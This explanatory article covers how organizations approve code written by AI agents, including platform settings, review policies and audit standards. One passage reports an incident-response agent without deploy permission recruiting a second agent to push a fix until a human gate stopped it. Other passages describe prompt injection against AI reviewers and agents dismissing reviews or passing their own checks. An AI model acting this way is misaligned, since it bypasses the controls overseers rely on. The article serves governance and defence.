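# Who approves code written by AI agents: review policies, AI approval and accountability

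## How code changes are approved, and who can now approve them

In code review, someone other than the author examines a change to a program, usually before it joins the project's shared code. Many software organizations also require an approval, which is a recorded review decision that counts towards permission to add the change. Until recently, the author and the reviewer were both people. Now coding agents, which are AI systems that write and submit code changes with little step-by-step direction, produce most of the new code at some companies, and AI reviewers examine it. At Intercom, which makes customer-service software, agents drive more than 93% of proposed changes in the two main codebases. Software approves more than 19% of proposed changes with no human reviewer, according to Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests*.

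Organizations that work this way have to decide whose approval counts, and for which changes. They have reached very different answers.

### From first edit to production

Suppose a sign-up form gives the minimum password length as eight characters, but the system requires ten. An engineer asks a coding agent to correct the text. The agent works on a branch, a separate version of the code where its edits don't affect anyone else. It opens a pull request (a proposed set of changes to be checked and reviewed before joining the shared code), pushes its one-line edit and requests a review. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent* (2025) describes this sequence for Copilot, the agent GitHub offers users of its code-hosting platform.

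The change must next pass the required checks, which are automated tests and scans, before it can merge. By default, GitHub does not run its automated workflows on Copilot's changes until someone presses a button labelled "Approve and run workflows", because those workflows may have access to passwords and permissions that a bad edit could misuse. Pressing the button lets the tests start but does not approve the change. Waiting for someone to press it slows the agent down, so GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) introduced a setting that lets administrators remove this step.

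A reviewer then reads the differences between the old and new code and chooses one of three responses, which GitHub calls comment, approve and request changes. A comment gives feedback without approving the change or requesting changes. An approval means the reviewer considers the change ready to merge. Whether a change needs approval depends on branch protection settings, which block merges into a branch until a pull request meets set conditions. These conditions can include approval by a code owner, a person or team responsible for particular files.

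Even a one-line change of wording can need careful review. When Intercom tried its AI reviewer on old pull requests, the reviewer flagged one such change. Staff assumed it had made a mistake, but the new wording contradicted a validation rule elsewhere in the code. A person reading only the changed line would have been unlikely to notice this.

Once the conditions are met, a person or an automated tool merges the pull request, which adds its changes to the shared code. Deployment then puts the merged code into production, the live service that customers use. At Intercom, deployment takes 12 minutes on average. If the change turns out to be wrong, the team can revert it by merging a second change that undoes it, or roll back the whole deployment to the previous version. When deployment is this quick, approval may be the last time anyone considers the change before customers see it.

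### Five roles that used to sit with two people

The password fix involved five tasks: requesting the change, writing it, reviewing it, deciding to accept it, and merging it. Before AI agents, two people usually did all five. In the typical case described in Google's book on software engineering, an engineer writes a change and sends it to a colleague, who comments until satisfied and marks it "looks good to me". The author then commits it. One colleague's mark is enough by default, though Google also wants consent from an owner of that part of the codebase and from someone with a qualification in the programming language. The author may fill both roles, so often only one other person is involved.

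An agent can now fill any of the five roles, including the least expected one, requesting. *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* (Clinton) describes an agent at Anthropic that investigates incidents and had no permission to deploy fixes. It contacted a second agent over Slack on its own initiative and asked it to push a fix, but a human review gate caught the attempt. Agents can also write the code. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) reports that an OpenAI team built an internal product of about a million lines in five months without typing any code by hand. Agents already review code routinely, and more than one in five code reviews on GitHub involve one, according to GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them*.

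Software can also approve changes. At the web-hosting company Vercel, an agent approves changes that a language model has classed as low-risk. GitHub has offered customers a similar option since September 2026, switched off by default (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*). In these automatic approvals, no person decides on the particular change. People decide beforehand, without seeing the code, which class of changes the software may accept. The agents on Lopopolo's team often merge their own pull requests.

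Deciding to accept a change is easy to confuse with merging it, because a log may record only the command. *Who Approved This?* (2026), an audit of a financial-technology startup, searched transcripts of agent sessions for approval and merge commands. This method can establish that an agent issued a command, but not who decided that it should. An engineer might have read every line and then told the agent to go ahead, or the command might have come from a script looping over a list of pull requests. Conversely, at the software company Ona, as Stark describes it, a low-risk change needs only the agent's review, but the record also identifies the engineer who merged it.

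Under the rule in GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, an engineer who asks Copilot for a change cannot supply the approval that the repository requires, so another reviewer must approve it. Otherwise, one person could have an agent write a change and then approve it without any colleague knowing. The rule applies separation of duties, the principle that no single party may both make a sensitive change and authorize it, and it treats the person who requested the change as one of its makers. It depends on Copilot having a bot identity, an account that belongs to the software rather than to a person. Some agents work through their users' accounts instead, and the platform then lists the user as the author of code they may never have read.

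### The policies in use, from strictest to loosest

In March 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Amazon, after a run of outages, would have senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. This would be the strictest policy to make the news, but Amazon denies that it exists. Internal documents reportedly cited a "trend of incidents" with a high blast radius, meaning that a faulty change does a great deal of harm. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) relays both the report and the denial. Amazon said that it had no such requirement, that only one of the incidents discussed was related to AI, and that none involved AI-written code. Such a rule would be difficult in practice because it applies only to changes that someone has identified as AI-assisted, and where agents write most of the code, it would send nearly everything to the most senior staff.

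A more common rule is one human approval for every change, whoever or whatever wrote it. Google has long required review for almost every change, however small. It cares more about whether other engineers can understand the code than about finding bugs, since many people will read and maintain the code later. GitHub's guide to reviewing agents' work gives a reason specific to AI: the human reviewer knows about past incidents and operating constraints that aren't recorded in the repository. The guide recommends an AI review before the human one, as "a prerequisite, not a replacement". The *AI Tool Use Policy* of LLVM, an open-source compiler project, also requires contributors to read and review all AI-generated code themselves before they ask anyone else to, so that they don't waste the maintainers' scarce time.

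Other organizations keep the human approval and add an AI reviewer that can only comment. Copilot's reviews work this way by default, and GitHub does not count them towards required approvals unless an administrator changes the setting. Anthropic launched a reviewer of this type in March 2026 because code output per engineer had grown 200% in a year and many pull requests were only being skimmed. It said of approval, "that's still a human call". Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the share of pull requests receiving substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% with the tool running, but this does not show how many defects were avoided. The policy also does not require the person who approves to read anything beyond the AI's findings, so a human could be recorded as the approver of what is in effect an AI decision.

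Vercel, Intercom and Ona no longer require human approval for low-risk changes. They sort pull requests into risk tiers, each with its own level of required scrutiny, or limit what the AI may approve. Anthropic also tiers its own code by risk and automates some approvals. At Vercel, changes to authentication, payments or infrastructure always need a person's approval, while changes to styling, documentation and tests usually do not. Vercel explains its reasons in *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*. Pull requests in that repository had waited 29 hours on average between being ready for review and merging. Reviewers approved over half without comment and rubber-stamped 18% in under five minutes. Intercom likewise feared that engineers facing large volumes of AI-written code would start approving it without reading it.

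The delay is a real drawback of human review. The lack of comments from reviewers is weaker evidence against it, because a careful reader who finds nothing wrong with a small change also leaves no comment, and five minutes may be plenty for a corrected typo. Vercel's figures show that human review was often quick and undocumented, but they don't show that it was useless.

The loosest policies let code merge first and leave any human review until afterwards. On Lopopolo's team at OpenAI, people may review pull requests but do not have to. Agents review each other's work and revise it until the agent reviewers are satisfied, and few conditions can block a merge. Lopopolo argues that when agents produce far more than people can read, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". He adds that the same practice would be irresponsible in a team with lower output. AgentField writes that it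 no longer uses the pull request to decide whether code is correct. The security company StrongDM goes further and forbids people to write or review code (McCarthy, 2026, *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*).

How easily mistakes can be corrected depends on what the software does. Lopopolo's product was an internal test version used by hundreds of people at OpenAI and some outside testers, and a mistake there does far less harm than one in a payment system. Even so, the team at first spent every Friday cleaning up poor AI-written code, and later handed most of that work to agents.

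### What approval is for

These policies differ partly on what an approval should accomplish. An approval has at least four purposes, and a policy can serve one but not another.

Of the purposes of code review, companies most readily measure catching defects, often by the revert rate, which is the share of merged changes that someone later undoes. This rate misses any defect that nobody notices. A second reviewer helps only by finding defects the first one missed, so an AI reviewer adds less than it seems to if it tends to overlook the same defects as the agent that wrote the code (correlated misses).

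Google requires review and approval before deployment partly to reduce the risk from malicious insiders, particularly where code can reach sensitive data. SLSA's *Source*, part of an open specification for software supply-chain security, requires at its highest level that two trusted people agree to every change in a protected branch, so that no one can subvert the software alone. For this purpose, the reviewer's independence matters as much as its skill. An AI reviewer might find more bugs than a tired colleague but offer little protection against an insider who can tell it what to ignore. Copilot, for instance, reads a repository's custom review instructions from the branch under review, so whoever submits a change can edit those instructions in the same pull request. To guard against a related weakness, Ona requires explicit approval from its head of product design and engineering for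 any change to its agent's review prompt, and it treats replacing the underlying AI model as a material change of policy.

Approval also leaves evidence for auditors that a change went through an agreed process. Automatic approval can leave better evidence than the human review it replaces. Vercel found that 52% of approvals under mandatory human review had no documentation, whereas its classifier now records a written rationale for every pull request. The rationale can help someone reconstruct what happened, but it does not by itself establish that anyone with authority accepted the risk.

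Under LLVM's rules, the contributor is always the author and is fully accountable for the code, whatever tool produced it. Intercom holds the person who ships a change accountable for the outcome, even when an AI reviewer approved it, and expects that person to watch it go live and be ready to roll it back. Where one prompt can lead an agent all the way to a merge, the closest thing to a responsible person is whoever typed the prompt. Conversely, a colleague who clicks "approve" without reading the change provides a name and an audit record but catches no errors.

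The evidence on code approval comes from several kinds of sources. Standards, platform rules and law establish what organizations must or can require, but reveal little about daily practice. Researchers use formal models to work out when an AI approval could replace a human one, given assumptions about how each errs. They can test those assumptions in experiments on code whose defects they already know. Data from public repositories cover many projects but mostly record which account acted, not who decided. Companies can see what happened in production, but they choose what to publish. An audit of one firm's records can follow individual approvals closely, but it covers only that firm. Press reports and surveys are less exact, but they can reveal pressures on engineers that logs don't record.

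## What audit and security standards require of an approver

None of the four texts cited most often on code approval requires a second person to read every line before it ships, though many engineers believe that compliance rules do. Only SLSA requires two people to agree to changes as a general rule, and only at its highest level. The other three, section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the SOC 2 criteria and the payment card industry's PCI DSS, leave the organization a good deal of choice about who or what approves.

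### Why the maker of a change should not also approve it

Suppose an engineer at a payroll company edits the code that rounds salaries so that the leftover fractions of a cent go to the engineer's own account. If the same engineer can approve and deploy the edit, nobody else has to see it. Separation of duties assigns one of those steps to a second person, whom the engineer would have to deceive or recruit. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (PCI DSS, 2024) gives this reason for separating roles between test and live systems: "two people would need to collude in order to hide an activity".

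A second person can also catch honest mistakes if they are skilled and attentive. Deterring fraud may require only that the engineer cannot control the reviewer or predict what the reviewer will notice. An automated scanner does not meet that requirement if the payroll engineer can run it in private and adjust the edit until it passes.

### Sarbanes-Oxley: a controlled process

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. Section 404 requires the management of a public company to assess its internal control over financial reporting every year, and at larger companies the outside auditor must also give an opinion on it. The section doesn't mention source code or reviewers, but it affects software because programs calculate and record the figures. If anyone can change the program that books revenue without being noticed, an auditor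 can conclude little about this quarter's figures from the fact that the program worked last quarter.

Auditors therefore test IT general controls, which cover access to systems, changes to programs and the running of those programs. An auditor typically picks a sample of program changes that went live and looks for evidence that the company authorized, tested and approved each one. The auditor also checks whether developers could have put their own changes into production alone.

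Companies usually assess these controls against a framework from COSO, a committee of five accounting and auditing bodies. Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* calls it the most commonly used framework for the purpose. In February 2026 COSO applied the framework to generative AI in *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI*, which recommends "independent validation steps (human or automated)" when a company deploys AI-related changes. That passage covers changes to AI systems themselves, such as a new model or prompt, and COSO leaves ordinary change management to its existing guidance. The passage also concerns validating a change rather than accepting it, so it doesn't give AI permission to approve code. For decisions with significant business, legal or regulatory impact, COSO suggests separating the AI's assistance from the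 authoritative decision.

COSO asks for human involvement in proportion to risk. Deloitte interprets the guidance the same way and says companies should tailor review, approval and separation of duties to each use of AI.

A company can still be relying on AI when a person gives the final approval. COSO distinguishes cases where management relies on an AI system's output as evidence for a financial control from cases where it doesn't. If AI matches journal entries to their supporting documents and a manager approves the posting from the AI's output alone, the company is relying on the AI, but it isn't if a person redoes the match on all the items or a sample. By the same reasoning, an engineer who approves a pull request because the AI reviewer found nothing is relying on the AI, even if the log names the engineer as the approver. Where a financial control depends on that approval, COSO's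 approach would call for the company to record the prompt, configuration and model version, and to explain how it samples the results and resolves exceptions.

### SOC 2: approval without a named approver

A SOC 2 report is an independent accountant's opinion on the controls at a service company, and business customers often want to see one before they hand over data. The AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, sets the criteria. *Who Approved This?* explains that under criterion CC8.1 an organization is expected to authorize, test, approve and implement changes in a controlled way, but the criterion does not prescribe two-person review.

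The AICPA lists points of focus under each criterion, which are matters to consider when applying it. Cloudaware's *CC8.1-8 Approves System Changes* quotes the one on approval: "A process is in place to approve system changes prior to implementation." It does not specify who approves them. Sensiba's *Software Development*, a guide for companies preparing for these audits, lists peer code review as one way to test changes, alongside regression tests and user acceptance tests.

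One of the AICPA's 2022 revisions to the points of focus favours having a second person approve changes. Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports* says it emphasizes segregation of duties, so that no one can approve or test their own work. However, Colby (2023) notes in *Trust Services Criteria (TSCs) for SOC 2 Reports* that the revision left the criteria themselves unchanged. A company can meet a criterion without addressing every point of focus, and the AICPA's *Trust Services Criteria* (2020) acknowledges that applying the criteria "requires judgment".

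An auditor who finds that developers approve their own changes has good reason to ask what the company does instead of having someone else approve them, but the finding does not automatically mean failure. A rule that no one may approve their own work also doesn't settle whose work it is when an agent wrote the code at an engineer's request.

### PCI DSS: the stricter rule applies to manual review

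PCI DSS applies to organizations that store, process or transmit payment card data. Its current version, 4.0.1, dates from June 2024. Requirement 6.2.3 requires them to review custom software for vulnerabilities before release, and an accompanying note allows the review to be manual, automated or both.

The well-known rule that someone other than the original author must review a change, 6.2.3.1, applies only if the organization performs manual code reviews. The reviewer must know both review techniques and secure coding, and management must then review and approve the change as well. "Management" here means a person whom the organization has formally made accountable for releases and who is neither the author nor the reviewer, so a manual review involves three people.

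The odd result is that an organization that relies on human review needs three people, while one that relies entirely on automated review needs none under this requirement. The PCI Security Standards Council partly explains this by saying that management approval makes the process harder to bypass. People under deadline pressure skip reviews, but a required automated check runs every time unless someone turns it off.

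Even when review is automated, Requirement 6.5.1 separately requires documented approval by "authorized parties" for changes to live systems. The explanatory column beside it describes these parties as individuals with enough authority and knowledge to understand the change's impact, but that description is advisory and doesn't add to the requirement.

The PCI Security Standards Council has since addressed AI directly in its *AI Principles*, which are also guidance. Under these principles, AI systems should not perform operations that require someone to formally accept responsibility, such as management-level approval. AI may supply input to an approval decision and then carry it out. It may also write, test and deploy software, but the whole path from creation to deployment should not run without a human who is involved and responsible.

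The Council's own example allows something looser than one human approval per change. When AI identifies and installs security patches, a responsible person would authorize this, and the authorization could range from blanket approval to separate approval for each system, depending on the risk analysis. A company could reasonably argue that a manager may likewise approve a narrow class of low-risk code changes in advance, but this extends the patching example, and an assessor might not accept it.

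### SLSA: two people, with an exception for robots

SLSA has the clearest rule on who can approve a change. At level 4, two "trusted persons" must agree to a change before it merges. Both must be humans whom the organization has authorized to propose and approve changes, so an AI reviewer cannot be one of them.

The two people may be the uploader and a reviewer, or two reviewers. If an agent submits the password fix from the previous section under a bot identity, the uploader is not a trusted person, so two people have to review it. The engineer who requested the fix can apparently be one of them. If the agent submits the same edit through the engineer's account, the record shows a trusted uploader, and one colleague's review is enough. An organization therefore needs one more review if it labels its agents' work honestly.

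SLSA is much less specific about what the reviewers do. They must review the final version, so any edit made after an approval needs another review, and the platform must show them clearly what the change would do. SLSA recommends, but does not require, that their review cover at least the security-relevant properties of the code.

An organization may, however, permanently exempt a "trusted robot" from a policy, for instance by letting it merge changes that two people haven't reviewed. The examples are bots that move code between repositories and Dependabot, which proposes updates to the outside libraries a project uses. A trusted robot must act in explicitly defined contexts, and it must be impossible for any one person to influence its identity or codebase. A general coding agent would be hard to fit within this definition because it does whatever its user types, whereas a bot that copies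 files between repositories has a narrow, fixed task.

These requirements apply only to companies that choose to aim for level 4. Levels 1 to 3 don't require code review, and the organization decides what process its repository follows.

### Where the demand for human review comes from

The stricter rule often comes from the company itself. In a SOC 2 audit, the company describes its own controls instead of following a standard list, and the auditor judges whether they are suitable for the criteria. In the fuller type of report, the auditor also judges whether the controls operated over a period of months. *Change Management*, a policy published by the software company Screendesk, requires anyone who alters the code or its configuration to get a colleague's approval. The chief technology officer must also approve major changes before release.

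CC8.1 did not require Screendesk to adopt that rule, but an auditor can now test whether Screendesk follows it. If only an AI reviewer approved a change, the auditor would record an exception, however good the review was. Bashi AI, the startup whose records a later section examines, made a similar choice when it offered approval by a non-author as its evidence for CC8.1.

A company can propose a different control, but writing a weaker one doesn't avoid scrutiny, because the auditor must still be satisfied that it is adequate. The company also needs to revisit its controls when the work changes. In the *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025) on METR, which evaluates AI systems, the auditor warns that controls may become inadequate "because of changes in conditions". For example, a policy written when people produced all of a company's code may now describe a process that nobody follows.

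Compliance software can make a company's habit look like a rule. Vanta's product automatically tests whether customers' controls are working. In a post on Vanta's user forum, *AI-Only Code Reviews and SOC 2 Change Management*, RK described plans to drop human approvers for some tiers of changes and asked how to configure the test for pull request approvals so that it wouldn't keep flagging automated merges as failures. Such a flag means that the merge failed a test in the tool. Whether the merge also breaches the company's control depends on what the company wrote in that control, but an engineer who sees the flag may conclude that SOC 2 forbids the merge.

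Some guidance still reflects an earlier version of the card standard, in which requirement 6.3.2 covered code review by someone other than the author. In version 4.0.1, requirement 6.3.2 is about keeping an inventory of custom software. KirkpatrickPrice's *PCI Requirement 6.3.2* describes the earlier version. SecurityMetrics' *Code Reviews* still cited 6.3.2 for code review after an update in November 2026, and applied the non-author rule to both manual and automated review.

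*The AI Exchange*, on the PCI Security Standards Council's website, features the security firm atsec, which requires its employees to review AI-generated material, including code, manually and in detail before using it. This policy is close to what engineers imagine PCI DSS requires, but it applies only to atsec's staff.

### How a policy with AI approvals would fare

A company might agree with its auditor that an AI reviewer approves low-risk changes, a person approves high-risk changes, and each week a person reviews every AI-approved merge. Whether this is acceptable depends on which standard the company has to meet.

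| Text | Who has to approve | Would the policy satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley section 404 | No approver named | Possibly, if changes to financial systems count as high-risk |
| SOC 2, CC8.1 | The organization, through a process it designs | Yes, if the auditor finds the controls suitable |
| PCI DSS 4.0.1 | "Authorized parties" | Arguably, if an accountable person has authorized the low-risk class |
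| SLSA source level 4 | Two humans, before the change enters the branch | No, for the changes that only the AI approved |

The weekly review doesn't make the policy meet SLSA because it comes too late. Auditors distinguish preventive controls, which stop a bad change from going live, from detective controls, which find it afterwards. The AI's approval is a preventive control, while the weekly review is a detective one. Where deployment takes minutes, a faulty change could run for most of a week before a person looks at it. That delay may be tolerable for a help page, but it is harder to accept for code that moves money.

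Still, the weekly review can deter people in a way that the AI reviewer cannot. Our payroll engineer might work out how to get an edit classed as low-risk and past the AI, but would know that a person will see it within days. This is a good reason to review every merge rather than a sample, and it means that nobody should do the weekly review of their own changes.

To test whether the policy worked in practice, an auditor would need a complete list of merges. The auditor could then check a sample of the low-risk merges to see whether each change met the written definition of low risk and whether the AI approved it before it was merged. The weekly review also needs a record of who did it, which merges it covered and what happened when the reviewer found a problem, since a calendar entry marked "done" would be poor evidence.

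The auditor should also examine changes to the AI reviewer's prompt and the policy's risk definitions. Someone who widens the definition of low risk shifts approvals from humans to AI without changing any pull request. COSO describes a similar case, in which an AI agent posts accounting reconciliations automatically when its confidence in a match is high enough. Any change to that threshold must be approved by more than one party and logged, then followed by sampling to confirm that the agent is still accurate. A company could apply the same controls to the AI reviewer's prompt and risk definitions.

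The weak point of a weekly review is the volume of code. The PCI Security Standards Council observes that code review is tiring and works best when reviewers look at small amounts of code at a time. A weekly batch of several hundred merges is far more than that, and if the company adopted AI approval because people couldn't keep up, the Friday reviewer will face the same problem.

### What auditors and regulators said in 2026

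Professional bodies have noticed the issue but not resolved it. The Center for Audit Quality (2026), which represents public company auditors in the United States, warned in August that AI tools were influencing how companies route and review work and changing "what the evidence looks like". The PCAOB, which regulates those auditors, asked for public comment that year, and dozens of letters put AI near the top of the problems for the board to address, according to Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026). CalCPA's *AI Standard Setting Regulation in Audit Part 1* finds that older standards still largely govern the AI that auditors use in their own work.

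These statements are about financial reporting and auditing in general, and none of them settles whether software may approve a code change. COSO's text is probably the most practical for now. *COSO AI Governance Internal Control Framework* (2026), by the accounting firm EisnerAmper, predicts that external auditors will increasingly refer to COSO's text when they evaluate controls over AI. Deloitte advises management to agree early with its auditors on what evidence will be enough. That is sensible, but two similar companies with different auditors could end up with different rules as a result.

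### Do two agents count as two parties?

If one agent writes a change and a second agent, perhaps another instance of the same model, reviews and approves it, has a second party approved the change?

There is some case for accepting a second agent as the approver, because it starts fresh, works from different instructions and can reject the change. COSO includes comparison across independent AI models among its methods for checking AI output. PCI DSS also allows for small teams where one person fills several roles. Its example is a developer with an administrator account in the development environment and a separate account with ordinary access to production.

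The small-team allowance doesn't prove much, however. Separate accounts limit what the developer can do in each environment and show which role the developer was acting in, but one person still holds both roles. PCI DSS presents the arrangement as a way to provide accountability where staff are few. COSO's comparison of models doesn't quite fit either, because it is a way to validate an output, and two instances of one model are not obviously independent.

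*Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap*, by Acciarri and Sullivan (2026) of the accounting firm PwC, concludes that companies should evaluate separation of duties across a whole chain of transactions instead of agent by agent. It describes a company whose agents handled sales, revenue, purchasing and pay on separate platforms. Each agent had acceptable permissions, and every access review passed. But together the agents completed a chain of transactions that no person had reviewed as a whole, and in 87 cases the company paid more in commission than it earned on the deal.

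The same test works for code. If one agent can write code but not approve it, and another can approve code but not write it, their permissions look properly separated. But if one engineer starts both agents and writes their instructions, that engineer controls the whole change. The payroll engineer wouldn't need to fool or recruit anyone. Using models from two different vendors wouldn't help, because both would still follow the same person's instructions.

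Suppose the company's security team runs the reviewing agent, and engineers cannot change its model, prompt or settings. The security team is then a second party, and it made its decision in advance when it set the rules. COSO recommends a similar division, in which one party configures the AI and another has the authority to approve or review its outputs. On this view, two instances of the same model could support separation of duties, provided different people controlled them. The same condition would apply to two different models.

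Even then, an AI reviewer offers weaker protection than a colleague. An engineer whose suspicious edit is rejected can disguise it a little and resubmit it. A colleague would start asking questions by the third attempt, but an AI reviewer that treats each submission as new won't connect them. A company could reduce this risk by limiting resubmissions and alerting a person to repeated rejections. The engineer could also hide text in the change to sway the reviewer, an attack known as prompt injection. The PCI Security Standards Council warns about such attacks and advises organizations to consider the AI system itself as a potential "malicious insider" when they analyse threats.

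For catching honest mistakes, who controls the agents matters less than whether they overlook the same defects. Two instances of one model may well do so, and the section after next discusses how much this weakens review. Adding agents doesn't help with responsibility, because two agents count as zero trusted persons under SLSA, and neither can give management-level approval under the Council's principles.

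A company whose only second reviewer is another agent has therefore added an automated check, possibly a very good one. To call this separation of duties, the company should be able to name a person or team who controls the reviewing agent and cannot be overruled by the author of the change.

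## What code-hosting platforms let organizations enforce

If a company wants its payments team to approve every change to payment code, it has to turn that policy into settings on the platform that hosts the code. The platform can check which accounts approved a change, what permissions those accounts have and whether the code has changed since they approved it, but it can't check whether anyone read the change.

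GitHub's *About protected branches* describes most of the settings in use. Administrators choose which ones to turn on for each protected branch. Protected branches in private repositories require a paid plan.

### Required approvals, and when they lapse

An administrator can require a set number of approving reviews before anyone merges into a protected branch. GitHub counts only reviews from accounts with write permission, and it doesn't let authors approve their own pull requests. Requiring one approval therefore brings in a second account, usually a second person's.

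A reviewer can also block a merge by requesting changes. If that reviewer is away, anyone with write permission can dismiss the blocking review, unless the administrator has limited who may do this. This default is convenient, but it is riskier if an agent has an engineer's login and instructions to get a pull request merged, because the agent could dismiss the review itself.

By default, an approval on GitHub still counts even if new commits follow it. Suppose a colleague approves the password fix from the first section, and the agent then pushes a second commit that weakens the password check. That commit can merge without anyone having read it. An administrator can prevent this by having GitHub dismiss stale approvals. GitHub then records the set of changes the reviewer approved and cancels the approval if that set changes.

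GitLab, which calls pull requests merge requests, has an equivalent setting. OpenSSF's security guideline *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved* warns that without this setting, an attacker could add dangerous code just before the merge. OpenSSF rates the missing setting as low severity, which seems too lenient for a team whose agents keep pushing commits after review. *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026) reports that on Anthropic's Claude Code team, an agent commonly does the follow-up work on open pull requests, such as fixing problems a reviewer found.

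The drawback is that even harmless updates, such as bringing the branch up to date or merging a related pull request into the target branch, cancel approvals. GitHub offers a compromise in which earlier approvals stand, but someone other than the person who made the latest push must approve it. That reviewer can check that the final commits respond to feedback and add nothing else. GitHub still recommends dismissing stale approvals for teams worried about people slipping new content into approved pull requests.

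The compromise has another weakness when agents have their own accounts. A reviewer who asks an agent to push a fix can then approve it, because the agent made the latest push.

Even GitHub's basic rule for counting approvals had a flaw until June 2023. GitHub combined approvals across pull requests, and users could merge into a protected branch without an approved pull request, as GitHub (2023) acknowledged when it ended the practice.

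### Code owners

Under a basic approval requirement, an approval from any reviewer with write permission counts. To require approval from a particular team, an administrator lists file paths and their owners in a file called CODEOWNERS, then turns on code-owner review. A pull request that changes an owned file can't merge until an owner approves it. If a path has several owners, approval from any one of them is enough, according to Charlie Labs, which makes the coding agent Charlie.

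This setting guarantees that an account on the list approved the pull request, but not that the list covers all the code that matters. For example, a function that rounds currency amounts might sit in a folder of shared utilities, and editing it would change what customers pay without touching any file that the payments team owns.

GitHub's newer system, rulesets, can require approval from a named team directly. The older branch protection rules can't, so Charlie Labs suggests using CODEOWNERS with a pattern that matches every file.

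### Required checks and merge queues

A required check must finish before a change can merge, but GitHub accepts a result of "skipped" or "neutral" as well as "successful". If a condition in the test configuration causes a security scan to skip a pull request, GitHub can treat the requirement as met even though the scan didn't run.

On GitHub, any person or software with write permission can set the result of any check, so an agent with that permission could mark the security scan of its own code as passed. Administrators can prevent this by naming the one application whose result GitHub will accept for each check.

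Two pull requests can each pass their tests and still fail together, for example when one renames a function and the other adds a call to the old name. GitHub's strict setting catches this by requiring each branch to be up to date with the target before it merges. However, after every merge, the other open pull requests need to be updated and tested again, which means a lot of waiting in a busy repository.

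With a merge queue, authors don't have to update their pull request branches themselves. Once a pull request has met the branch's conditions, someone with write permission adds it to the queue. GitHub then combines it with the latest shared code and the pull requests already in the queue, and runs the required checks on the result. If the checks pass, GitHub merges the pull request.

The queue would catch the renamed function if a test runs the new call. It might miss the error when two pull requests each add a 10% discount to the same order. Each change is correct alone, the combined code may still pass the tests, and nobody reviews it.

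### Administrators are exempt by default

By default, branch protection doesn't apply to administrators or to anyone whose role includes permission to bypass it. At a small startup where most engineers are administrators, a rule requiring one approval may apply to hardly anyone. An agent using an administrator's login is also exempt.

GitHub has a setting that also applies the rules to administrators. It is worth turning on, though an administrator who can edit the rules can also turn it off. An auditor collecting SOC 2 evidence would therefore want to see the history of changes to the settings as well as the current settings.

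### Whose account the agent uses

Anthropic's *Configure GitHub access* explains that Claude Tag, a product in beta, has a bot identity and opens pull requests as Claude through an application registered with GitHub. Charlie Labs warns that if an agent instead uses an engineer's login or access token, GitHub cannot distinguish the agent from the engineer. Any approval the agent submits then appears under the engineer's name, as happened at Bashi AI.

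The platform can apply different rules to an agent only if the agent has its own account. For instance, GitHub can hold back automated workflows on Copilot's changes because it can identify them. An administrator can likewise keep a bot out of the team that approves payment code. Charlie Labs advises companies to allow only humans on approving teams, to give agents no administrator or bypass permissions, and to protect people's credentials. Protecting credentials may be the hardest, since an agent running on an engineer's laptop may be able to use any logins it finds there.

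Giving an agent its own account can also remove a safeguard. When an agent opens a pull request through an engineer's login, the engineer is the author and can't approve it, so a colleague has to. If the agent uses a bot account instead, the engineer can ordinarily approve the pull request. SLSA's two-person rule, by contrast, requires an additional review when the author is a bot.

### Copilot as author and as approver

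The rule on requesters closes this gap for Copilot. GitHub still lets the requester submit an approval, but doesn't count it. Under an earlier version of the rule, from July 2025, someone who assigned an issue to Copilot could not approve the resulting pull request at all. Neither version helps in a repository that requires no approvals.

The current rule excludes approval by the person who asked for the pull request. Copilot also takes instructions from anyone with write permission who mentions it in a comment, so a colleague could have it rewrite much of the change and then approve the result. GitHub's guide doesn't exclude that colleague's approval.

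Since September 2026, Copilot can also be the approver. Every Copilot review now includes an assessment of whether the pull request is ready to approve, which by itself has no effect on merging. If administrators allow it, Copilot can go further and submit an approval that counts towards the required number, as a colleague's would. GitHub leaves this off by default and offers it as a public preview. Control over it sits at three levels:

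- Enterprise administrators can keep it off everywhere or let each organization within the enterprise decide.
- Organization administrators can turn it on or off for all their repositories, enable it for specific ones or leave the choice to repository administrators.
- Repository administrators can turn it on or off and choose which file paths Copilot may approve.

Copilot's approval lapses when someone pushes new commits. GitHub compares this to the dismissal of a human reviewer's approval, which happens only if an administrator has turned on the setting for it, so turning it on is safer. Copilot doesn't review the new commits unless someone requests another review or the repository is set to review new pushes automatically.

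Copilot can review changes that Copilot wrote, but it is unclear whether it may approve them. In August 2026, GitHub (2026) extended automatic Copilot reviews to pull requests by bots, including its own coding agent. GitHub's announcement of Copilot approvals a few days later neither excludes these pull requests nor expressly allows Copilot to approve them. The usual ban on authors approving their own work may not apply, because GitHub gives the Copilot reviewer a dedicated bot account.

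Copilot can probably approve its own changes wherever an administrator has enabled approvals for the files concerned. A company should test this in a spare repository before relying on it. The engineer who requested a change can't supply the required approval, but if Copilot can, the engineer could take the change from request to merge without involving a colleague, which the rule on requesters was supposed to prevent.

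### Cursor's approval agent

Cursor, an AI coding tool, has an agent that assigns reviewers based on code ownership and past commits, and can approve low-risk pull requests. Cursor's *PR Routing & Approval* states that the agent "does not replace a full code review". The customer sets the highest risk level the agent may approve, according to a June 2026 version of Cursor's documentation copied by Tech Dev Notes. The agent can also wait for Cursor's separate bug and security reviewers, and withholds approval if their findings need a person's attention.

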